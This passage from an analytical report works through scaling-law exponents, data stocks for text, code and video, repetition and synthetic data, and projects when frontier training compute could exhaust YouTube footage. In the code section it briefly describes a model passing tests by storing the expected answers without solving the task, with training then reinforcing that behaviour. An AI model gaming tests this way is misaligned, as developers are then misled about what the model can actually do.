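Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, ran an IsoFLOP experiment on video. Their models learned by diffusion, as in the image experiments of Tong and colleagues. The team first trained models of 17 million to 260 million parameters to find how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. (The batch size is the amount of data the program processes before each adjustment of the parameters.) With those settings, they trained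 models at five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and obtained

N = 1.58 × C^0.4146

Since the exponents add up to about 1, b is about 0.585. This makes video data-hungry, with an exponent between the 0.53 for language and the 0.63 for images that Tong and colleagues found in dense models.

The number of tokens per parameter is also higher than for text. For 5.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives a best size of 0.64 billion parameters. The team trained a model of 0.72 billion, the nearest their design allowed, on 140 billion tokens. That is almost 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the ratio for text. Under the text rule, the same compute would go to a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens. The loss was within 0.15% of the team's prediction, which supports their loss formula, but confirming that 0.64 billion was the best size would require training several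 models of different sizes at the same budget.

The formula of Yin and colleagues gives about 210 billion video tokens at 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 58 billion for text. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives a model of about 185 billion parameters and the 450 trillion tokens mentioned above. They warn that fits on small models and low-resolution video may not apply at larger scales, and they did not study how resolution or frame rate affects the result.

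A later study of driving footage suggests the opposite. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) also trained diffusion models from scratch, in over 200 runs with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They measured data by the number of 2.5-second clips a model had seen, counting repeats. With the number of clips fixed, loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.21; with model size fixed, the exponent for the number of clips was about 0.74.

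The best configurations shifted toward larger models as the budget grew, because a larger model lowered the loss that further training could reach. Longer training was the quickest way to improve a given model, but that improvement soon ran out. The team does not publish a value for b, but putting its two exponents into α/(α + β) gives about 0.22, less than half the value of Yin and colleagues.

That estimate is weak because the two exponents come from separate fits and no model processed more than 28 million clips. But the studies also disagree about actual model sizes. Besnier and colleagues expected a model with 9 billion parameters to be close to compute-optimal at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, after processing about 10 million clips, or 7,000 hours of video. For the same budget, Yin and colleagues' formula gives a model with about 0.9 billion parameters, a tenth of the size.

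The subject matter may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues worked on general video generation, while Besnier and colleagues used footage from front-facing car cameras, which record roads, traffic and buildings, mostly while moving forward. A model could plausibly run out of new things to learn from such footage sooner and then benefit more from extra parameters. When Besnier and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model, its loss was 3.6% above their prediction. They attribute this to the lower learning rate they needed to keep training stable.

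Other teams have fitted scaling laws to models that predict video token by token. Besnier and colleagues cite two such studies, one on driving and one on world models for video games. World models predict how a scene will change, often given an action. Besnier and colleagues argue that neither study's results apply directly to diffusion models, because the training objective and the amount of available data differ.

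### Why the exponents disagree

For text, Tong and colleagues got 0.53 and 0.59, Khandelwal and colleagues got 0.50, and Wu and colleagues got about 0.35. Since all three studies measured text, the spread of 0.24 must come largely from differences in models, training and text selection. That spread is more than twice the widest gap that any one of the studies found between text and vision.

The differences within each study are therefore more informative than the exponents themselves. In Tong and colleagues' work, the exponent for vision was higher than the one for language by 0.10 in dense models and 0.05 in mixture-of-experts models. Khandelwal and colleagues found no difference. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the multimodal exponent ranged from about 0.04 below the text exponent to 0.03 above it. Data probably needs to grow somewhat faster for images than for text when the model has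 to predict the images, but the difference could be close to zero.

Training settings can shift an exponent by as much as the choice of data. Yin and colleagues repeated their analysis with one fixed learning rate and batch size for all models. The errors they report imply that this raised a from 0.41 to about 0.52, which would lower b from 0.59 to 0.48, so video was data-hungry only when the settings were carefully tuned. With the fixed settings, parabolas and the loss formula also gave very different exponents, whereas the two methods nearly agreed with good settings.

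This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found low values. They adjusted the learning rate to model size but used the same batch of 8 million tokens for all sizes, and they took the losses for smaller budgets from partway through longer runs. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, which avoids part of the problem that misled Kaplan and colleagues. Still, their exponent for text is closer to Kaplan's 0.27 than to Hoffmann's 0.50, which suggests that some of the problem may remain.

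In a mixture-of-experts model, N can mean either active or total parameters. Tong et al. and Wu et al. count only active parameters, while Khandelwal et al. count all of them. In the two larger models for which Khandelwal et al. give both counts, 31% and 30% of the parameters are active. As long as that share stays about the same, the choice of count hardly affects b. It does affect the level, because the same run has over three times as many tokens per active parameter as per total parameter.

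It is unclear whether the design itself raises b. It did so for language in the experiments of Tong and colleagues, but Khandelwal and colleagues found 0.50 with mixture-of-experts models and cite an earlier fit of 0.49 for such models. For audio, they found 0.38, compared with 0.58 in earlier work on dense models. They suggest that both the design and their more carefully filtered recordings contributed to the lower value. Better data could therefore lower the exponent, since the model would learn more from each token.

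All of these fits also come from small training budgets. The largest models of Wu and colleagues used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/85,000 of the largest known training run. An error of 0.05 in the exponent b changes the predicted data requirement by a factor of 1.9 when a fit is extrapolated from 10²¹ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Code

The text rule is a reasonable starting point for code, since Hoffmann and colleagues found the same equal growth for code. Khandelwal and colleagues found a b of 0.50 for text that included some code, but they did not fit the code separately.

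The best number of tokens per parameter could still differ from 20 for code, because code has stricter syntax than prose and repeats many standard passages. But even if code needed 80 tokens per parameter, four times the ratio for text, the best amount of data at a given budget would only double.

### From exponents to amounts of data

The table shows how much the compute-optimal amount of data would grow between 10²¹ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if each exponent held over the whole range.

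| Fit | Kind of data | b | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lower estimate | Text | 0.50 | 710 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Text | 0.53 | 1,050 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Images | 0.63 | 3,900 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | Text | 0.59 | 2,300 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | Images | 0.64 | 4,400 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text and images | 0.50 | 710 times |
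| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio | 0.38 | 150 times |
| Shukor and colleagues | Images as input, text as output | 0.47 | 480 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Images as input, text as output | 0.31–0.38 | 60–140 times |
| Yan and colleagues | Pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.45 | 370 times |
| Yin and colleagues | Video | 0.585 | 2,200 times |

Yin and colleagues' fit gives 210 billion video tokens at 10²¹ FLOP. If b is between 0.50 and 0.63, extrapolating from that point gives a compute-optimal amount of about 150 trillion to 800 trillion tokens at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If b were as low as the 0.22 implied by the driving study, the amount would be only about 4 trillion. That value deserves less weight because it comes from a narrow range of footage and an indirect calculation, but it shows how little researchers have established about video at large scale.

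With a higher exponent, a stock of a given size runs out at a lower level of compute. Suppose that text and video both called for 58 billion tokens at 10²¹ FLOP, with b at 0.53 for text and 0.63 for video. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, text would call for about 60 trillion tokens and video for about 225 trillion. If the usable stock of each were 100 trillion tokens, the developer would have enough text but too little video. Video would run out at 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and text at 1.3 × 10²⁷, about nine times as much compute.

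With ten times as much video, or 1,000 trillion tokens, text would run out first, and the video would be enough for training budgets of up to 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So video can run out later than text even when training on it calls for more tokens at the same compute. In this example, the two would run out at the same compute if there were about four times as many video tokens as text tokens. If video also started from the higher level that Yin and colleagues found, 210 billion tokens instead of 58 billion, there would have to be about 15 times as many.

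## Where text and code stand

By the plain test, text is still compute-limited, by a margin that depends on whether repeated text counts. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, which counts each distinct token about three times, is enough for a compute-optimal run of 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)² = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Without repetition, the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens are enough for only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's run. The margin falls to a factor of 1.5 with 50 trillion distinct tokens, the low end of the range, and rises to 24 with 200 trillion.

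These margins would not last long, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that trend continues from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, a compute-optimal frontier run would need all 100 trillion distinct tokens around August 2026 and the full 300 trillion around the start of 2028.

### Why text can run out sooner

Both dates assume 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers exceed that ratio to make their models cheaper to run, a practice called overtraining. If a developer uses k times the optimal ratio, then D = 20kN, and the compute at which a run uses up D tokens falls to

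C = 0.3D²/k

At k = 5, which Villalobos and colleagues consider a reasonable choice, a training run would use up 300 trillion tokens at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of the compute-optimal figure. At k = 10, it would use up the 100 trillion distinct tokens at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4's training compute.

How far a developer should overtrain a model depends on how much people will use it. Using a simple model of revenue and costs, Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could maximize profit. In 2024, Meta trained two Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens each. The ratio of tokens to parameters was nearly 100 times the optimum for the model with 8 billion parameters and 10 times the optimum for the one with 70 billion. Developers tend to keep the largest models closer to the optimum because overtraining them is expensive.

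The optimum for mixture-of-experts models is unclear. Several developers of these models publish their token counts, although the companies with the largest budgets generally do not. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a larger NVIDIA model processed 15 trillion tokens chosen for breadth and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the highest counts of the group, 32 and 33 trillion for two models.

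| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 120 billion | 25 trillion | 2,100 | 210 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 360 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 110 |
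| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 34 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends for its active parameters, but almost exactly the number it recommends for its total parameters. The rule comes from dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model like V4-Pro, the relevant size is probably between the two counts, because every parameter can store something but each token trains only a few of the experts.

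Training V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND formula. A compute-optimal dense model would use 5.7 trillion tokens at that budget, and DeepSeek used nearly six times as many. At larger budgets, the optimal number of tokens for models like V4-Pro also depends on the scaling exponent, which is disputed. For a run of Grok 4's size, extrapolating from 58 billion tokens at 10²¹ FLOP with Tong and colleagues' exponent of 0.59 gives about 130 trillion tokens, which is more than the distinct stock. Khandelwal and colleagues' exponent of 0.50 gives 41 trillion, the same as for a dense model.

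### The projected dates

The first projection by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), was that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their estimate of the supply of high-quality text, about 10 trillion tokens, was too low. Llama 3's training set alone exceeded it in 2024, in line with the projected date, but V4-Pro has since used more than three times the estimated supply.

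The 2024 projection combines two forecasts of training-set size. One extends past growth of about 2.4-fold a year across some 80 language models. The other starts from projected compute and converts it into tokens with the square-root rule. Villalobos and colleagues weighted the two equally and got a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock. Their accompanying summary gives an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They expected models to be using about 400 trillion tokens by then, so they put the crossing at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP rather than 2.7 × 10²⁸. Fivefold overtraining brings the date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

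The last of those dates has passed, and no training set in the table is close to 300 trillion tokens. Disclosed sets have also grown more slowly than projected. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give 58 trillion in 2026, but V4-Pro used 33 trillion. From Llama 3 to V4-Pro, training sets grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, the largest disclosed set would reach 100 trillion tokens in about 2029 and 400 trillion in about 2032.

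This makes the later half of the interval seem more likely for developers who publish their figures. But none of the models in the table used more than about 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining, a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, so companies with much larger budgets may already be using far more text. For those companies, the earlier half seems more likely, given the growth of compute. The disclosed counts overstate how much of the human-written web the developers in the table have used, because they include code and, in NVIDIA's case, synthetic text.

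More human text would not delay the shortage for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding text from closed platforms and private messages, for a total of about 3,000 trillion tokens, would delay it by a year and a half. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

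### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs out of fresh text can repeat the old text. The usual starting point is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. As Villalobos and colleagues summarize it, repetition could make up for a cut of up to 75% in the amount of text. A developer left with a quarter of the text can go through it four times, hence the common rule that four passes, or epochs, cost little compared with fresh data. Muennighoff's team described the benefit with a formula for the effective amount of data:

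D_eff = U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant that limits the benefit of repetition. D_eff never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), however many passes the developer makes. The team estimated this cap at between 3 and 15 times U. Four passes are equivalent to training once on about 2.6 × U distinct tokens at the lower end of that range and 3.7 × U at the upper end.

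In this formula repetition can stop helping, but it can never do harm. Real models overfit, which means that they memorize peculiarities of the training text and get worse at predicting anything else. To measure this, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same text. They added a penalty to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which in its simplest form is

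P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and doubling the distinct text halves it. A more flexible version of the penalty fitted better and showed that each extra pass over the text raises the penalty more than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that three competing formulas recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

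| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Beyond a certain compute budget, a developer with a fixed amount of text should make the model larger and repeat the text less. Muennighoff's team had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the text. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that recommendation to a choice in the earlier analysis.

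Developers can prevent part of the damage. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes memorizing harder. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, ten times the standard weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters repeatedly on 100 million distinct tokens. Strong weight decay, tuned together with the learning rate and the number of passes, lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They also hid some of the earlier tokens while models predicted the next one, which brought a smaller gain that they estimate to be worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Hiding tokens worked on code as well as prose.

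Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of distinct text hurts larger models more. Hoffmann's formula cannot represent this because its data penalty is the same for every model size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a formula with separate terms for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. This formula implies that for any fixed amount of text, there is a model size beyond which results get worse, even with unlimited compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that larger models could extract up to two more orders of magnitude of scaling from a fixed stock of text, but their estimate relies on Hoffmann's formula, so it is probably too high.

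Bryant and Liu's formula implies that developers should buy less text and make more passes over it when text is expensive. This is compatible with the advice of Lovelace and colleagues, who start with a fixed amount of text, whereas Bryant and Liu let the developer decide how much to buy.

Qin and colleagues divide training into three regimes for a model of a given size:

- Compute-bound: further passes or paraphrases still lower the loss.
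- Data-bound: they have stopped helping, and only new text would.
- Model-bound: the model is too small to benefit from any further text.

In their experiments, the compute-bound regime shrank as models grew and the amount of fresh text per parameter increased. Their fitted formula implies that, at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can add at most the equivalent of four more training sets' worth of fresh text for a model with 600 million parameters, and about two for a model with 3 billion. For V4-Pro's active parameters and token count, the formula implies that DeepSeek would gain no more from repeating its whole training set any number of times than from adding 15% more fresh text.

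That last figure is very uncertain, because V4-Pro has about 80 times as many active parameters as the largest model in the fit. A theoretical study that Qin and colleagues cite found that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, larger models benefit more from repeated data. But in the experiments on language models, repetition has consistently helped large models less than small ones. If this holds at the frontier, the 100 trillion distinct tokens are a better guide to the limit than the effective stock of 300 trillion.

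### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new training text, most simply by rephrasing existing documents. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the paraphrases worked better than repeating the original documents for models below about 50 million parameters, but worse for models above about 190 million. They extrapolate that paraphrases will be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

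Other studies they cite are more favorable. One found that rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and another reported a speedup of five to ten times when about 30% of the training text was rephrased. Qin and colleagues measured whether a model can learn more from a fixed stock of text, which does not necessarily follow from faster training. The paraphrasing model probably matters too. A small one can add little to the original document, while a stronger one could add facts and explanations from its own training, though much of that knowledge would come from the same human text.

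Repeated training on the output of other models carries a further risk. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that models trained this way gradually lose information about human writing, so their own output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek removed mass-generated and templated pages from V4's web data. NVIDIA, by contrast, designed synthetic datasets to improve legal skills, factual recall and answers to multiple-choice questions, and released them with Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer can check and balance text it generates for a purpose, but it knows little about how machine-written web pages were produced.

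Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the results. AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues were less sure that synthetic data would work for ordinary prose, because software can't check whether an essay is good.

### Code and checkable tasks

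By volume alone, code is limited by data rather than compute. The Stack v2 has about 8.5 trillion tokens after near-duplicates are removed. That is enough for a compute-optimal training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. Three times as much code would support about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still less than Grok 4 used. NVIDIA's collection of fresh GitHub code, which runs to the end of September 2025, adds only 173 billion tokens.

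Developers of general models train on code and text together, so code never needs to fill the whole training budget. Muennighoff's team found that either adding code or repeating text could compensate for cutting the amount of text by up to 75%.

Code differs from prose mainly in that a computer can run a program and check the result. This lets developers turn compute into new training signal through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes and failures. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The developer supplies ten tests, each a list with its correct answer. The model writes 16 programs, and four pass every test. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. Nobody had to write the four programs that passed,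 and the model can produce new attempts for as long as the developer has compute.

Such training teaches the model nothing from a task if all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail. As the model improves, it starts to pass some tasks every time, so the developer soon has to find harder ones.

A rough calculation suggests that a developer can run out of useful tasks well before running out of compute. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes 6 more. For a model of V4-Pro's size, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention or the compute needed to run the tests. V4-Pro's pretraining compute would be enough for over 1.2 billion such attempts. A developer with 100,000 tasks could make more than 12,000 attempts at each, but most tasks would stop being useful long before that.

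Recent model reports show developers training models on more varied tasks. *Kimi K2* describes generating synthetic examples of agentic work, in which a model acts over many steps, at large scale, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. An environment combines tasks with software the model can act in and a way to score the result. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) attributes higher accuracy in competitive programming, competition mathematics and software tool use to a diverse set of environments. DeepSeek added agentic data midway through V4's training to improve its coding. These are developers' accounts of their own products, and good results after such training do not show how much of the improvement came from task variety rather than extra compute.

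The method fails when the tests are poor. In the example, the correct answer for a list containing 5, 5 and 3 could be 5 or 3, depending on what the user wants. If no test includes a repeated number, training equally rewards programs that return either answer. If a test contains the wrong answer, training penalizes correct programs. A model may also pass the tests without solving the task, for example by storing the ten expected answers, and training will then make that behavior more common.

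Tests also cover only part of what makes software good. They can show that a program returns the right number, but are much worse at showing whether other programmers can maintain it or whether it does what the customer wanted. Long projects are harder still, because a model may work for hours and receive a single pass or fail at the end, with little indication of which decisions mattered.

Developers can make new tasks from existing code by undoing a past bug fix, asking the model to repair the bug, and checking the result with the project's own tests. This works only if the old project still runs and its tests detect the bug. Models can also write tasks and tests, but someone then has to check that the tests are sound.

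Extra compute therefore has different uses for text and code. People write too slowly for the supply of fresh text to keep up with the growth of compute. Once that supply runs out, extra compute goes to training on repeats and paraphrases, which seem to lose value as models grow. For code, extra compute can generate new attempts, which stay useful as long as developers can supply varied tasks with reliable tests. Such tasks are scarce, but developers can produce more by spending money and programmers' time.

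## Where video stands: the estimate worked through

On the central estimate, compute limits learning from video, and will until about 2030. Ten years of YouTube uploads come to 2,400 trillion tokens at 256 tokens a second, while a compute-optimal run of Grok 4's size would need 41 trillion. But this result depends on assumptions that researchers can't yet settle. If 10 tokens a second are enough, or if only 1% of the footage is worth training on, the largest developers may already have enough compute to train on all the usable video.

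### From hours to FLOP

The central case assumes one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame for YouTube's 2.6 billion hours. A compute-optimal run would use up all 2.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens at

C = 0.3 × (2.4 × 10¹⁵)² ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

with a model of 120 trillion parameters. That is about 3,500 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will get there in log 3,500 / log 5, or 5.1 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the date is the summer of 2030.

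At 10 tokens a second, the same footage is only 95 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run would use all of them at 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 5.4 times Grok 4's compute. Training compute grows by about that factor in a year, so by this estimate the trend passed the level needed to use all of YouTube's footage around August 2026.

Cutting the tokens by a factor of 25 cuts the compute required by a factor of about 640, because the compute required scales with the square of the token count. Each factor of ten in the token count moves the date by only 2.9 years, because compute grows exponentially over time.

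A tokenizer that uses fewer tokens per second of video makes footage run out sooner, because a developer can process more of it with the same compute. With Grok 4's compute, a developer can process 41 trillion tokens. At 256 tokens a second, that is 44 million hours of footage, or 1.7% of YouTube. At 10 tokens a second, it is 1.1 billion hours, or 43%. The calculation doesn't show whether a model learns as much from an hour of video at 10 tokens a second as at 256.

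YouTube holds about 9.5 trillion seconds of video, so 41 trillion tokens work out at 4.3 tokens per second of video. A developer with Grok 4's budget is compute-limited above this break-even rate and data-limited below it. A transcript of continuous speech comes to about 3.3 tokens a second, so a developer who trained only on the spoken words would already be short of data. The break-even rate rises with the budget, to about 12 tokens a second at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 86 at 2 × 10²⁹.

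### What moves the answer

Models that generate video need many more than 256 tokens a second. *Summer-22B* (Ryu and Han, 2025) describes how the company fal built one from scratch. The model's clips are 352 by 640 pixels at 24 frames a second, and each token covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels across eight frames. That makes 880 tokens for every eight frames, or 2,640 a second.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The rows on the data exponent start from the text rule's 58 billion tokens at 10²¹ FLOP and vary how quickly the compute-optimal amount of data grows from there. The last two rows use the formula that Yin and colleagues fitted to video, which also starts from a higher number of tokens.

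| Case | Tokens (trillion) | Compute that uses them up (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2,400 | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 3,500 | 5.1 |
| 10 tokens a second | 95 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 2,640 tokens a second | 25,000 | 1.9 × 10³² | 380,000 | 8.0 |
| 10% of footage usable | 240 | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 35 | 2.2 |
| 1% of footage usable | 24 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.35 | Already passed |
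| Data exponent 0.45 | 2,400 | 1.8 × 10³¹ | 36,000 | 6.5 |
| Data exponent 0.63 | 2,400 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 43 | 2.3 |
| Video fit | 2,400 | 8.7 × 10²⁷ | 17 | 1.8 |
| Video fit, 2,640 tokens a second | 25,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁹ | 960 | 4.3 |

The video fit moves the date from the summer of 2030 to the spring of 2027. But that row mixes two kinds of token. Yin and colleagues studied video generation, where tokens are dense, and they may have found that video needs many tokens per parameter partly because each of those tokens contains so little. If so, the stock should be counted in dense tokens too. In the last row, which does this using fal's rate as a stand-in, the date is late 2029, less than a year before the central estimate. The two dates are close partly by luck, because the finer tokenizer raises the stock by a factor of ten while the fit raises the demand for data by almost as much or more,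 depending on the budget.

If developers can use only a tenth of the footage, the last row's figure falls to about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is less than two years of growth in training compute from Grok 4. The usable share depends on access and filtering, and nobody has a good estimate of it yet for YouTube as a whole.

Other corrections would make the stock of video last longer. There may be much more video outside YouTube than on it. If the total is 14 times the YouTube figure, as Villalobos and colleagues assume, the compute needed to use it all rises by a factor of about 200, and the date moves 3.3 years later. Also, few developers would spend a whole training run on video. If video makes up a tenth of a run's tokens, the stock lasts until the run's total compute is a hundred times larger.

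Even without these corrections, video in the central case supports 64 times as much compute as the effective stock of text.

### How fast training compute is growing

All these dates assume that training compute grows fivefold a year. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gives that rate for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The central case arrives in early 2030 at sixfold growth and in the middle of 2031 at fourfold.

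The starting point is less certain than the rate, because Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, is more than a year old. At the trend rate, the largest run by November 2026 would be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, the whole site would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used a site of that size for a single three-month run.

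Fivefold growth is faster than growth in the chip supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a faster rate for the largest single site, whose capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

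Neither longer training runs nor a growing share of the world's chips can sustain compute growth indefinitely. In an analysis of training times, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs and warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If one developer's compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100% in about three years, so its growth would have to slow well before then.

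If annual growth in compute dropped from fivefold to 2.5-fold in July 2028, the largest run would reach 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP in early 2032 instead of the summer of 2030, so the video would last longer. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that scaling will probably continue through 2030 but will need infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

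*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines whether data or something else would limit training. It estimates how large a training run each of four constraints, taken separately, would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, for data centers spread across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
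| Data of all kinds | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. The chips must process one batch of data before they start the next, and each batch takes a minimum time that grows with the size of the model, so adding chips increases the amount of training possible in nine months only up to a point. Considering all four limits, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030 and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

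A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, a third of the video in the central case. Developers would therefore run short of power before they ran out of YouTube video. Using up the footage would take 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is near the top of the range for power and suggests that the summer of 2030 is an early date for the central case. At 10 tokens a second, however, a run with about a seventieth of the compute that Epoch AI considers feasible would use up the footage.

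Epoch AI's calculation for video is close to the one above, but uses a lower token rate. Epoch estimated that the internet holds around 10 trillion seconds of video, counting YouTube's videos and assuming there is not much more elsewhere. It also estimated the number of images at about 10 trillion, because people take roughly a trillion photographs a year.

The number of tokens per second of video was hard to estimate. Chameleon-34B, a model of that time, used 1,024 tokens for each image, but researchers had built an encoder that needed only 32. That encoder chose its tokens from a smaller list than a language model does, so each token carried less information. Epoch AI therefore lowered the figure to 22 and used it for every image and every second of video, with a plausible range from 2 to 290.

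Ten trillion seconds of video at 22 tokens per second is 220 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on video alone. If the largest training runs keep growing on trend, they would reach that size in the summer of 2027. At 2 tokens per second, the video would support only 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4's run, and at 290 it would support 2.5 × 10³⁰. A 145-fold difference in token rate therefore makes a 21,000-fold difference in compute.

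Adding images brings the visual total to about 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. It then claims that visual data would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. That seems too high given its central figures. Adding 440 trillion visual tokens to its 500 trillion text tokens would multiply the compute by about 3.5. A tenfold increase would require roughly tripling the data, for example if images and video each contributed as many tokens as text.

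The wide range for data also comes from multiplying several uncertain quantities. For the high end, Epoch AI starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion visual tokens. It assumes that both double by 2030, that 80% is discarded as low-quality, and that models train on the rest ten times. That gives about 20,000 trillion effective tokens. Later experiments on repeated text suggest that, for large models, it is optimistic to count repeated data as nearly as useful as new data for ten passes. Without the repetition, the high end would fall to about a tenth of the tokens and a hundredth of the compute, or roughly 10³⁰ FLOP.

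### The next-pixel forecast

Yan and colleagues also conclude that compute is the main bottleneck, in their case for models that read still images one pixel at a time. They forecast that such models will become practical within five years. For this forecast, they set a target of about 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They estimate from their fits that reaching it takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

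At that budget and a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, the optimal setup for classification is a model with 81 billion parameters trained on half a billion images. Completing pictures well takes a smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, but about 2 billion images, or about seven times the 300 million in the team's training set. At 32 by 32 pixels, it would take 16 billion images, 54 times as many as the team had.

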